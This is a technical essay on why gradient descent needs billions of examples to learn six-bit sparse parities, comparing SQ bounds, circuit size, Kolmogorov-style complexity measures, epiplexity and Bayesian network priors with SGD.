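For k = 6, w grows at rate w^5. It doubles after 15/64 of a time unit and goes to infinity after 16/64, so the first doubling takes fifteen sixteenths of the total time. Meanwhile, the irrelevant weights stay at 1 and together outweigh the relevant one in every block. The output has the right sign noticeably more than half the time only when the relevant weight stands out in all six blocks. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3 and large blocks, this network spends almost all its time before convergence with an error above 49%.

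They looked for the hidden growth directly in ordinary networks. When the labels came from a parity, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values during the plateau, but not in the same way when the labels were random. The gap between the gradients on relevant and irrelevant weights was also within a small factor of the value for the all-ones neuron, and it tended to widen during training. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the proofs operates in networks that the proofs don't cover.

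A similar jump occurs as the dataset grows. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) trains networks on k-sparse parities by gradient descent with added random noise, and finds that the error falls from high to low once the dataset is large enough. A moderate amount of noise reduces the amount of data needed.

### More neurons, fewer examples

Since the SQ bound involves the product of weights and examples, a wider network might manage with less data. Edelman and colleagues give a construction in which it does. Each hidden neuron starts with s of its weights at 1, chosen at random, and the rest at 0. If all six relevant positions happen to be among the s, the neuron behaves like an all-ones neuron on s inputs instead of n, and its signal is far stronger. The formula for g_i gives these figures for k = 6:

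| Weights that start at 1 | Neurons for each one that includes all six positions | Examples at which the random error equals the signal |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 of 101 | 1 | 3.2 billion |
| 25 of 100 | 6,731 | 2.0 million |
| 9 of 100 | 14.2 million | 3,641 |

All the neurons use the same examples, so extra width requires more computation but no more data, apart from a small increase to guard against false alarms among so many neurons. The number of neurons multiplied by the number of examples stays between 3 and 52 billion, while the number of examples falls by a factor of almost a million. Edelman and colleagues compare the fortunate neurons to winning lottery tickets. Their theorem for networks trained in this way requires a width of about (n/s)^k and about n²(s/k)^(k−1) log n examples. They expect that limiting the size of the gradients would remove the factor n².

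Reducing the number of examples can require far more computation. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Suzuki and colleagues that needs a number of examples proportional to n, but a width and a number of steps that are both exponential in n. Width doesn't help in the kernel regime, where training barely changes the features and the required number of examples still grows as n^k.

Edelman and colleagues also did about 200,000 training runs, mainly to see whether networks with standard training make the same trade. They used fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples, which the networks went through repeatedly, and widths from 10 to 100,000. With n = 100 and k = 3, wide networks often learned the parity perfectly from datasets far smaller than n^k, which is a million. Starting each neuron with only two nonzero weights worked best. More width never hurt, and it raised the chance of success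 and lowered the data and steps required. Barak and colleagues saw diminishing returns from width, but their networks received fresh examples at every step, so reducing the data required was less useful.

In some of these runs, the chance of success fell as the dataset grew, though this effect disappeared in wider networks. Paren reports something similar for Transformers on parities in which half the bits are relevant. With a fixed number of training steps, a larger set of distinct examples could lower the final accuracy, because the network was slower to fit even its training data. The number of examples alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computation training takes. For n = 100 and k = 6, any such number is also extrapolated from theory and easier cases.

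### Networks built to imitate other learners

The SQ bound applies to averages, but gradient descent can use a batch size of 1, so that each gradient comes from a single example and can reveal all of its bits and its label. Abbe and Sandon use this to prove that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time, there is a network of polynomial size that learns the same class by SGD on single examples, with almost the same accuracy. Building the network requires knowing the algorithm but not the target function or the data.

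The construction makes the network work like a computer. Some weights serve as memory, and other parts form circuits that compute the imitated algorithm's next step. When a new example arrives, the circuits make the ordinary SGD update change exactly the memory weights that the algorithm would overwrite and leave the circuits intact. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, SGD learns parities in polynomial time. A network with about n² weights and a number of layers proportional to log n is large enough.

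The result still holds with a small amount of noise. If the algorithm uses t examples, the network can tolerate an error of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at every step. For elimination on 100 bits with 107 examples, the limit is slightly less than one part in a million, but the theorem concerns large n, so this only indicates the scale.

Precision here means that little noise gets into the gradient of each example. It doesn't mean that the gradient is close to the average over all inputs, and the construction in fact fails if it is. The gradient from one example is a terrible estimate of that average but contains the whole example. The exact average contains almost nothing about S. Abbe and Sandon make the failure precise with a lower bound on the error of any network trained by noisy gradient descent. For a randomly chosen k-sparse parity it reads

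error ≥ 1/2 − (F/σ) × (1/B + 1/C(n, k))^(1/4),

where B is the batch size, σ is the size of the random noise added to the weights, and F measures how much the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random. With a batch size of 1 the last factor is at least 1, and the bound excludes very little. As the batch grows, the factor falls towards C(n, k)^(−1/4), which is tiny when k is large. With exact averages and with the network size, the number of steps, the gradient size and 1/σ all polynomial in n, gradient descent can learn k-sparse parities only if k stays bounded as n grows. Six-bit parities remain learnable in this sense, at a cost that grows as a power of n.

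The constructed networks look nothing like the ones people train, and Abbe and Sandon see no practical reason to use them. But the construction shows that the difficulty of learning sparse parity isn't inherent in the SGD update. It arises when a network starts from ordinary random weights, which aren't set up to store examples and solve equations. In some of Barak and colleagues' experiments, each batch was a single example, and the number of steps still grew as a power of n. Singh and colleagues leave open whether SGD on ordinary networks can ever use the information in single examples to beat the SQ bound.

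## Does needing many examples mean that a function is hard to compute?

A function can take many examples to learn and still be easy to compute. Gradient descent may need billions of examples to learn the parity of six bits among 100, because it has to find out which six matter. Once those bits are known, five logic gates can label any new input. Conversely, a single example can be enough to identify a function that nobody could ever evaluate.

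### Gates and neurons for six-bit parity

Call the six relevant bits x1 to x6. The circuit is

a = x1 XOR x2, b = x3 XOR x4, c = x5 XOR x6

d = a XOR b

parity = d XOR c

Each line is one layer of gates, so the depth is three. If only AND, OR and NAND gates are available, three of them make one XOR, which brings the total to 15. The other 94 inputs aren't connected to the circuit, so its size would be the same with a million input bits.

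A small neural network works too, because the parity depends only on s, the number of relevant bits that are 1. Let six ReLU units each add up the six relevant bits with weight 1 and subtract 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The output is then

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s−1) + 2 ReLU(s−2) − 2 ReLU(s−3) + 2 ReLU(s−4) − 2 ReLU(s−5).

For s = 3 this is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for s = 4 it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. As s grows, the output zigzags between 0 and 1. Threshold units, which output 1 if s is at least some number and 0 otherwise, make the formula even simpler:

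[s ≥ 1] − [s ≥ 2] + [s ≥ 3] − [s ≥ 4] + [s ≥ 5] − [s ≥ 6].

The weights don't have to be exact. If the thresholds lie halfway between whole numbers, each of the six weights can be off by almost 1/12, because six such errors add up to less than one half.

Barak and colleagues note that k ReLU units are enough to compute any k-sparse parity. Constructions with outputs of +1 and −1 often use one more unit. *Complexity Matters* (2024) lists k + 1 ReLU units whose biases fall in steps of two, and Singh and colleagues give k + 1 threshold units with output weights of magnitude at most 1.

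Shoshani and Shamir also start from a network of k + 1 units, so that training can't fail for lack of suitable weights. They prove that gradient descent with added noise, initialized with ordinary random weights, needs a number of steps exponential in k to make any real progress on a fixed k-bit parity. Their theorem requires several hundred relevant bits for networks of ordinary size, so it doesn't cover a six-bit parity.

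Some networks do fail because they can't express the function. If every hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the fifth power, the output is a polynomial of degree at most five. Its correlation with a six-bit parity is exactly zero for every choice of weights, as Barak and colleagues point out, so more examples wouldn't help the network learn that parity.

### Full parity and shallow circuits

Parity is known as a hard function in circuit theory, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers. One example is a circuit that takes an OR of ANDs, where each gate can have any number of inputs. Flipping any relevant bit changes the parity, so each AND has to check all the relevant bits and can cover only one row of the truth table. The parity of all 100 bits therefore needs 2^99 ANDs, or about 6 × 10^29.

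With a third layer, we need far fewer gates, about 10,750, because we can split the 100 bits into ten groups of ten, compute the parity of each group, and then combine the ten results. But no fixed number of layers keeps the number of gates small when the number of bits, n, is large. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that with d layers, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as 2^(c × n^(1/(d−1))) for some positive constant c.

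In this bound, n is the number of bits in the parity, not in the whole input. A six-bit parity takes 32 ANDs and one OR, no matter how many irrelevant bits the input also contains. The bound also doesn't apply to neurons, because a neuron can add up its inputs. The ReLU formula, extended to 100 bits, computes the parity of all 100 with 100 units in one hidden layer.

### Small circuits need few examples in principle

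The size of a circuit does limit the statistical sample complexity. There are fewer than 2^88 circuits with five two-input gates on 100 bits. By the counting argument behind the Occam bound, with 99% confidence, any such circuit that fits 650 random examples is at least 90% accurate. So if a learner needs billions of examples to learn a function that has a small circuit, the data contain enough information but the learner is failing to use it.

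*A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a post with slides from a talk, reports a similar result for neural networks trained by Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weights instead of searching for good ones. With some important caveats, such a learner needs little data if a small circuit computes the target function. When a reader asked whether this covers the XOR of 1,000 bits, the short answer was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent".

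### A function that one example identifies

For the converse, we need a function that is easy to identify but infeasible to compute. Let h be the first truth table on 100 input bits, in numerical order, that no circuit of up to 10^24 gates matches on more than 51% of the rows. Such tables exist because there are too few circuits to match every table this well. There are fewer than 2^(1.7 × 10^26) circuits of this size, and each matches more than 51% of the rows for at most one table in 2^(3.6 × 10^26).

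A short program can compute h by going through the tables in order and trying every circuit on each one, but this would take more than 10^(10^25) steps. No practical shortcut exists, because any circuit that does noticeably better than guessing needs more than 10^24 gates.

Suppose a learner knows that the target is either h or its negation, which gives the opposite label on every input. One labeled example is enough to tell which, so the sample complexity of this class is 1, although neither function can be evaluated in practice.

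To tell h from its negation, the learner has to know the value of h on the example's input, which takes the same hopeless computation. A function g avoids this problem if it outputs 0 whenever the first bit is 0 and otherwise applies a function like h to the remaining bits. Any example whose input starts with 0 then reveals whether the target is g or its negation. The learner needs two examples on average and almost no computation to identify the target, but still can't label the inputs that start with 1.

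### Pseudorandom functions

A *pseudorandom function* is easy to compute and can in principle be identified from few examples, yet no efficient method can learn it. Anyone with its secret key can evaluate the function in polynomial time. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function from a completely random one with more than a negligible advantage, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

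For example, AES, the standard encryption method, scrambles 128-bit blocks using a 128-bit key. We can turn this into a function of 100 bits by padding the input with 28 zeros, encrypting it and keeping only the first bit of the result. Cryptographers believe that such functions behave like pseudorandom ones. The key adds only 128 bits to the length of the program, and a circuit for the function needs a few tens of thousands of gates. If wrong keys match the labels no more often than chance, 135 random examples identify the key with 99% confidence. But there are 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

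No other efficient method can work either. Suppose some efficient learner reached 51% accuracy on new inputs. We could then test any unknown function by giving the learner labelled examples of it and checking its predictions on 40,000 further inputs. If the function is completely random, the new labels are coin flips and the learner averages 50%. A score of 51% is four standard errors above that, so we could distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandom. The argument applies to SGD on any network of polynomial size trained for a polynomial number of steps, since such training is itself an efficient algorithm.

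A neural network of manageable size can compute the pseudorandom function. Abbe and Sandon cite the general rule that if a Boolean function is computable in T steps, a neural network with size of the order of T² can compute it. Anyone who has the key can write down the weights for the pseudorandom function.

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn in a stronger sense than parity is. Gaussian elimination learns a noiseless parity quickly, and SGD can imitate it on Abbe and Sandon's specially built network. Nobody can build such a network for pseudorandom functions, because there is no efficient learning algorithm for SGD to imitate.

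However, this conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, whereas the SQ bound for parity doesn't. As Liu and Pass (2020) note in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, pseudorandom functions exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If P equalled NP, neither would exist, and an efficient learner could find a small circuit whenever one fitted the data.

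### Five functions compared

The table gives figures for 100 input bits. The second column leaves out the fixed part of the program. The fourth column is for an ideal learner and 99% confidence, except in the last row, where it is for 99% accuracy.

| Function | Bits to describe | Gates | Examples in principle | SGD on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of six arbitrary bits | 30.2 | 5 | 37 | Billions of examples |
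| Parity of a random half of the bits | 96.3 | 49 | 103 | Weights × examples around 10^28 or more, by the SQ bound |
| Pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key | 128 | Tens of thousands | 135 | Out of reach, as for any efficient learner, if the cipher is secure |
| h, the short program that runs too long | 0 | More than 10^24 | 1, to distinguish h from its negation | No network of feasible size can compute it |
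| Random truth table | 1.3 × 10^30 | About 10^28 | 5 × 10^30 | Out of reach |

The number of examples rises with the length of the description, but the number of gates doesn't. The function h has the shortest description but needs more gates than either of the parities or the pseudorandom function. Neither description length nor gate count predicts the last column well. The half parity takes fewer than 50 gates, and its description is only about three times as long as the six-bit parity's, but SGD needs billions of examples to learn the six-bit parity and an impossible number to learn the half parity.

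### Adding running time to program length

Since K ignores running time, h counts as simple. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes it. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it, apart from rounding, as

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log2 t,

where p is a program that prints x within t steps and |p| is its length in bits. For a function, we can take t to be the number of steps needed to label one input. The program for h then costs more than 10^25 bits, because the logarithm of its running time is that large.

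Sparse parity remains simple under Kt. The most compact program needs only 30.2 bits for the positions, but it has to regenerate the sets in order, which takes perhaps ten billion steps and adds 33 bits. A program that lists the positions plainly needs 42 bits for them but finishes in about a thousand steps, which adds only 10 bits. The plain list is therefore the better description under Kt, at about 52 bits plus the fixed part.

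Kt doesn't measure how strongly each relevant bit correlates with the label, which affects how many examples are needed to find those bits. Take the function that outputs 1 when at least four of the same six bits are 1. Its program stores the same list and takes about as long to run, so its Kt is nearly the same. But each relevant bit now has a correlation of 0.31 with the label, compared with zero in a parity, and a few hundred examples are enough to pick out all six by checking each position separately. Kt can also differ between functions that are equally hard to learn from ordinary random weights. For example, the parity of bits 1 to 6 has a lower Kt than the parity of six arbitrary bits.

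Kt is directly related to search time, as *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) explains. The paper describes an algorithm called FAST, which in phase i runs every program of l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. A program finishes in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The work roughly doubles with each phase, so finding a program for x takes about 2^Kt(x) steps. Trying every program can take far more steps than elimination, and this step count is not an estimate of how long gradient descent takes.

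A *speed prior* turns this kind of cost into a probability. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan and colleagues study a variant that follows Kt more closely:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the running time. A program that takes twice as long counts half as much. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program generates a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on this prior makes only on the order of log m mistakes in m predictions. The labels of a sparse parity, with the inputs in numerical order, form such a sequence. The predictor therefore needs little data, but it isn't practical, because neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time.

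The penalty for slow programs is also mild, since it adds only 100 bits for a program that runs for 2^100 steps. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* similarly calls this kind of speed prior very close to Solomonoff's except for programs that take more than exponential time. It mainly argues that neither prior describes SGD, which learns whatever reduces the loss soonest. Guessing 10 parameters correctly and then another 10 is exponentially easier than guessing all 20 at once. A sparse parity can't be learned in stages like this, because a partly right guess is no better than chance. The post's experiments cover image classification and modular addition, not parity.

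We could give time more weight by adding the number of steps itself instead of its logarithm. The measure KT does this, counting the steps the program needs to produce any single bit of the string. According to *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017), the KT of a truth table and the circuit size of its function are within a polynomial of each other, up to factors of the logarithm of the table's length. But six-bit parity has a tiny circuit, so it is simple by this measure too.

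Another option is to set a time limit in advance. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. Unlike K, it is computable, because we can run every program up to the limit. This takes exponential time, and Liu and Pass prove that computing K^t efficiently is as hard as breaking cryptography. For any polynomial limit slightly above the length of x, one-way functions exist if and only if there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. Most strings are close to incompressible, so K^t is usually easy to estimate roughly, and the difficulty is in computing it exactly. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit on what efficient procedures can recover from the string alone, since finding a short, fast program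 can be infeasible even when one exists.

### Epiplexity

The measures so far apply to the function or its table. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from a dataset X. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and can draw samples from them, within a time limit T. Among these programs, they choose the one that minimises

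|P| + expected value of log2(1/P(X)).

The first term is the program's length. For the best program, this length is the *epiplexity* of X, which measures the structure in X. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of X that remains unpredictable. A conditional version covers labels given their inputs.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and the maximum entropy. The same is true of the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, this output has at least n − 2 bits of entropy and at most a constant amount of epiplexity, apart from negligible terms. But K^t is at most k plus a constant for each of these strings, because a short, fast program can print the string from its seed.

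Sparse parity is a different case. Suppose the dataset contains m labels with their inputs. A program that gives every label a probability of 1/2 is very short but leaves m bits of entropy. The parity program leaves no entropy, but it is longer because it needs 42 bits to list the positions and somewhat more code. Once m exceeds this extra length, the parity program is the best. That takes a few hundred labels at most if the extra code is short. The epiplexity is then the length of the parity program, and the entropy is zero. Neither depends on how many examples gradient descent needs, which is billions.

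The labels of a pseudorandom function also count as fully predictable if its key is fixed, even though no efficient learner could find the key. This is because a model can store the key, as one does in a proof by Finzi and colleagues, and with enough labels such a model beats random guessing. Their result for pseudorandom generators isn't affected, because the seed is random and so no fixed program can contain it. The definition limits the time needed to run the model, not the time needed to find it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) also describes the quantity being defined as static and independent of how learning is carried out.

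Finzi and colleagues criticise an earlier measure, V-entropy, for limiting only the time needed to use a model, and present their own measure, epiplexity, as limiting training time too. The definition of epiplexity doesn't limit training time, but their practical estimates do. To make these estimates, they train neural networks and describe each network by its training run, so training time counts towards the limit. Their simpler estimate adds up how much the loss exceeded its final value over all training examples.

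For a six-bit parity, this method gives a very different answer from the definition. The loss stays near 1 bit per label for most of the training and then drops to zero. If the plateau lasts three billion examples, the estimate is about three billion bits for a function that takes 30 bits to specify. If training stops before the drop, the estimate is close to zero and the labels look like noise. Finzi and colleagues warn that this method isn't rigorous and that it usually gives estimates several times as large as their more careful method does. They also mention that one could restrict the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would make the difficulty of finding the model part of the measure.

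Their experiments with cellular automata show how differently networks can respond to functions of almost the same complexity. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. An eight-bit number specifies the rule. Language models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps:

| Rule | Next value of a cell | What happened in training |
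|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | Loss quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | No progress |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | Steady progress as computing power grew |

Rules 30 and 54 each take two gates per cell per step, so their descriptions are equally short and their circuits are the same size. The estimated epiplexity was high for rule 54 and close to zero for rule 30.

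Rule 30, however, may have been hard to compute rather than hard to find. In another experiment, with only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the result as well as possible. Forty-eight steps may be more than the model can carry out before it answers. Six-bit parity doesn't have this ambiguity, because a single hidden layer of six units computes it exactly.

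## Is the cost of parity due to the network's prior or to its training?

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Six-bit parity is simple by description length and by circuit size, yet gradient descent needs billions of examples to learn it. One possible reason is that random weights hardly ever produce a sparse parity, so its prior probability is very low. The other is that its prior probability is high enough, but gradient descent fails to reach the function.

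We can separate the effect of the prior from that of training by considering a learner that never trains. It repeatedly draws random weights, discards every network that gets a training label wrong, and predicts with the rest. This is exact Bayesian inference with the network's own prior. It would take far too long to run, but we can still calculate how many examples it needs to learn parity. It needs at least hundreds of millions for infinitely wide networks of the usual kind, but only thousands for a small network.

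### Very wide networks

As the hidden layers of a fully connected network get wider, with the usual scaling of the weights, its random outputs approach a *Gaussian process*, in which the outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The prior then depends only on the *kernel* κ(z, z'), the covariance between the outputs on inputs z and z'.

All first-layer weights come from the same distribution, so no input position is special. In plus/minus-1 form, the kernel depends only on how many of the products z_i × z'_i are +1. Like any function of n signs, it is a weighted sum of parities of those products, and because it treats all positions alike, parities of the same size have the same weight:

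κ(z, z') = sum of λ_|S| × χ_S(z) × χ_S(z') over all S,

where |S| is the number of positions in S. A random draw is therefore a sum of all 2^n parities with independent Gaussian coefficients, and λ_|S| is the variance of the coefficient of χ_S. When z' = z, every χ_S(z)² is 1. If we scale the outputs so that their average square is 1, the weights have a fixed total:

sum of C(n, j) × λ_j over all j from 0 to n = 1.

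Even if a kernel gave this whole total to the six-bit parities, each would get only one part in 1.19 billion. Ordinary kernels give them much less. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without thresholds, the kernel is

κ = (√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t)) / π,

where t is the average of the products z_i × z'_i. With n = 100, the total divides up as follows:

| Bits in the parity | Number of such parities | Share of the total | Weight of each parity |
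|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 1 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 16% | 0.000032 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 1.3% | 3.3 × 10^(−9) |
| 6 | 1.19 billion | 0.4% | 3.3 × 10^(−12) |

Parities of three or five bits get nothing in this network, though they would if the units had thresholds.

This is another form of the preference for functions that change little when one bit flips. Flipping one of 100 bits lowers t from 1 to 0.98, where κ is 0.98085. The average squared change in the output is twice the difference between 1 and κ, or 0.038, whereas flipping a relevant bit of a parity gives a squared change of 4. The average frequency is the sum of the average squared changes over all the bits, divided by 4. It is about 0.96 for a random draw and 6 for a six-bit parity.

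The weight of a parity doesn't depend on its description length. The parity of bits 1 to 6 gets the same weight as the parity of any other six bits. The parity of all 100 bits is the only one of its size, so it gets all the weight at that size, but because the average frequency is 0.96, that weight must be less than 1% of the total. Its true share is many orders of magnitude smaller.

The number of examples follows from the geometry behind the SQ bound. After m examples, with inputs z_1 to z_m, the Bayesian prediction is a weighted sum of the m functions κ(z, z_1), …, κ(z, z_m). The labels affect only the weights in this sum. The parities of k bits are C(n, k) perpendicular directions of length 1, and by Pythagoras's theorem m functions can capture at most m units of their combined squared length. Since the kernel treats all positions alike, each parity gets the same share on average over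 the random inputs, so

expected squared error ≥ 1 − m / C(n, k).

With a million examples, the prediction captures at most 0.08% of a six-bit parity. Capturing half of the parity takes at least 596 million examples, and reaching 90% accuracy takes at least 740 million if the rest of the prediction behaves like Gaussian noise. For fixed k, the number of examples required grows as n^k. A better training method couldn't reduce this number, because this learner doesn't train.

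Kaarel Hänni describes the same prior in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, based on calculations he calls loose. He compares learning with it to fitting a polynomial. He suspects it generalises badly because it can't learn the intermediate variables that a circuit would use to build up its answer. He therefore argues that an explanation of why deep learning generalises well should not also apply to this limit.

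### A small network with random weights

A network with only a few hidden units has a very different prior. Take six threshold units, with thresholds drawn from 0.5, 1.5, …, 5.5. Let each of their 600 input weights be −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and each output weight −1 or +1. To compute f_S with the threshold formula for parity, every unit needs a weight of +1 on the six relevant positions and 0 on the other 94. Random weights achieve this with a probability of 3^(−600), or 2^(−951). The thresholds must also be all different and match the signs of the output weights, which costs another 12 bits. Other weights may compute the same function, so

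P(f_S) ≥ 2^(−963).

This probability is tiny, but the number of examples needed depends only on its logarithm. By the reasoning behind the Occam bound, the Bayesian learner's average chance of picking a function with an error above 10% after m examples is at most 0.9^m / P(f_S), which falls below 1% at about 6,400 examples. With n = 200, the exponent in P(f_S) is 1,914 and the learner needs about 12,600 examples. Doubling n roughly doubles this bound, but it multiplies the kernel's bound by 69 and the estimate from the rough n^(k−1) rule for gradient descent by 32.

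The exponent is much larger than the 30.2 bits needed to specify the six positions. The network has to store S separately in each of its six units, and each unit also uses 1.6 bits for every irrelevant position. If each weight were zero with probability 94%, the exponent would be about 245, and 1,650 examples would be enough. The weight distribution thus greatly affects the exponent and the number of examples needed, although the parity's Kolmogorov complexity does not change.

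The same calculation with 50 threshold units covers the parity of half the bits. The two middle rows are for 90% accuracy:

| Learner, n = 100 | Parity of six bits | Parity of half the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 99% confidence | 37 | 103 |
| Bayesian, small random network | At most 6,400 | At most 53,000 |
| Bayesian, infinitely wide network in the kernel regime | At least 740 million | At least 6 × 10^28 |
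| SGD on an ordinary network | Billions | Out of reach |

The kernel figure for six bits is lower than the SGD figure, but it is only a lower bound. C(n, k) is also smaller than n^k by a factor of about k!, which is 720 for k = 6.

The small networks in this calculation have exactly as many units as they need. Suppose the network has 1,000 units and output weights can also be 0. Describing an unused unit then takes only 1.6 bits, to set its output weight to 0, while describing a unit in use takes about 163 bits. The bound rises to 16,400 examples. With a million units it exceeds ten million, so this argument gives no finite bound for infinitely wide networks.

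### The circuit prior

The talk behind *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* claimed that its result on small circuits holds even for arbitrarily wide networks, if the prior is scaled suitably. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), whose work the talk presented, prove a result of this kind in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*.

In these networks, the output is the sum over the N units of the last hidden layer, divided by N. Networks in the kernel regime divide by √N instead. With √N, random contributions of either sign add up to an output of order 1, and the network can fit data through tiny coordinated changes in all its units. With N, random contributions nearly cancel out, so a sizable fraction of the units must change to become useful for the task before the network can produce outputs of +1 and −1.

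The prior probability of coming within a given squared error of the target is about e^(−Ns) when N is large. Vaintrob and Hänni call s the *reduced entropy*. It measures the cost of the target per hidden unit and doesn't depend on the width. Because the probability itself falls exponentially as the network widens, they make the penalty for training errors grow with the width too. Their learner chooses weights in proportion to

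prior × exp(−N × b × training loss),

where b doesn't grow with N. With a fixed penalty, the prior would eventually outweigh any fixed amount of data.

Their theorem applies to networks of fixed depth with uniformly distributed Boolean inputs. Under these conditions, the infinitely wide learner can learn a family of functions from polynomially many examples if and only if a network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, can compute the functions to within a small error. Both conditions are equivalent to the reduced entropy growing at most polynomially with n.

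One half of the proof copies a small network of W units into a wide one of N units by replacing each original unit with N/W near-copies. Each copy has to match its original in at most about n + W + 1 numbers, where n is the number of input bits, and its remaining weights can stay random. For a six-bit parity on 100 bits and a small network of seven units, this is 108 numbers per unit, no matter how wide the wide network is. The other half shrinks a wide network by keeping a sample of its units. Only a few directions in the units' activity carry information from the data, so the proof preserves those and redraws the rest from the prior. The resulting small network's output is close to the wide network's on every input.

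The theorem requires a bounded activation function, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU. It gives no usable constants, and the powers of n depend on the depth. For a fixed k such as six, it doesn't separate this learner from a kernel learner, because n^6 is also a polynomial. When k grows with n, the kernel learner needs more than polynomially many examples, while a parity still has a small network. Vaintrob and Hänni don't call their result a theorem about circuits, because their constructions don't preserve depth. They also don't claim that training finds the distribution they study.

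In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, the claim that a network can learn the XOR of 1,000 bits was likewise limited to Bayesian learning. The reader who asked about it was thinking of a circuit with about 2,000 gates and depth 10, but according to the replies, a network of depth two is enough. The calculation with random weights of −1, 0 and +1 supports the claim, because with 1,000 threshold units it gives a bound of about 10.4 million examples, which is large but far below 2^1000.

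Some proposed pseudorandom functions have small networks of fixed depth, so the theorem implies that this Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many examples to learn them. If these functions really are pseudorandom, no efficient training method can learn them, and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is not limited to parity.

### Does SGD sample from the prior?

On ordinary data, the gap can be very small. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network got all 10,000 training images right. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images, for which there are 2^100 possible labellings. For comparison, they drew a million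 labellings from the Bayesian distribution.

The two samples shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. For each method, a few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability, and a labelling's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. An average labelling has a probability of about 10^(−30). The test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian learner.

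Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that networks generalise mainly because of the bias already present in random weights, and that the optimiser has a secondary effect. The evidence for this conclusion is strong for these tasks.

However, these experiments estimated the Bayesian distribution using infinitely wide networks, which have a kernel prior. A learner with that prior needs hundreds of millions of examples to learn six-bit parity. The experiments therefore show that SGD behaves like a kernel learner on tasks where a kernel learner does well. They give no evidence that SGD follows the circuit prior, under which learning parity would take much less data.

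Two choices in the method also make it unsuitable for studying hard functions. Mingard and colleagues discarded runs that failed to fit the training set within a time limit, but such a failure can be a sign that the function is hard. They could also measure SGD's probabilities only for labellings that appeared often. For labellings with many errors, they calculated the Bayesian probability and conjectured that SGD's would follow the same pattern.

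Their measure of complexity, the *critical sample ratio*, doesn't single out short programs either. It is the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input close by. Labellings with a low ratio were more probable and had fewer errors. For a parity, every input is one bit flip away from an input with the opposite label, so the ratio is as high as possible if "close by" includes one flip. By this measure, a network that prefers simple functions should avoid parity.

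An infinitely wide network isn't a perfect model of training, even on digits. In the same setting, Mingard and colleagues tested the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps on such a network. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs ended in a labelling that the kernel also produced. All three methods had test errors between 1.6% and 1.9%, so comparing error rates alone would not have revealed the difference.

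Mingard and colleagues later predicted the complexity of trained networks from the prior, using finite networks and Boolean functions on seven bits. But with seven bits there are at most 35 parities of any one size, so the differences in difficulty that separate the learners at n = 100 hardly exist there.

### Short programs or small gains

Some researchers go further and describe deep learning as a tractable search for programs. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob discuss a version of this idea that Bushnaq presented in a talk.

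Random bits are more likely to encode a given short program than a given long one, because the bits after a program's end are free to vary. Bushnaq proposes that simple functions similarly leave more of a network's weights free to vary, and so take up exponentially more of the parameter space. Fitting the data by local search would then roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

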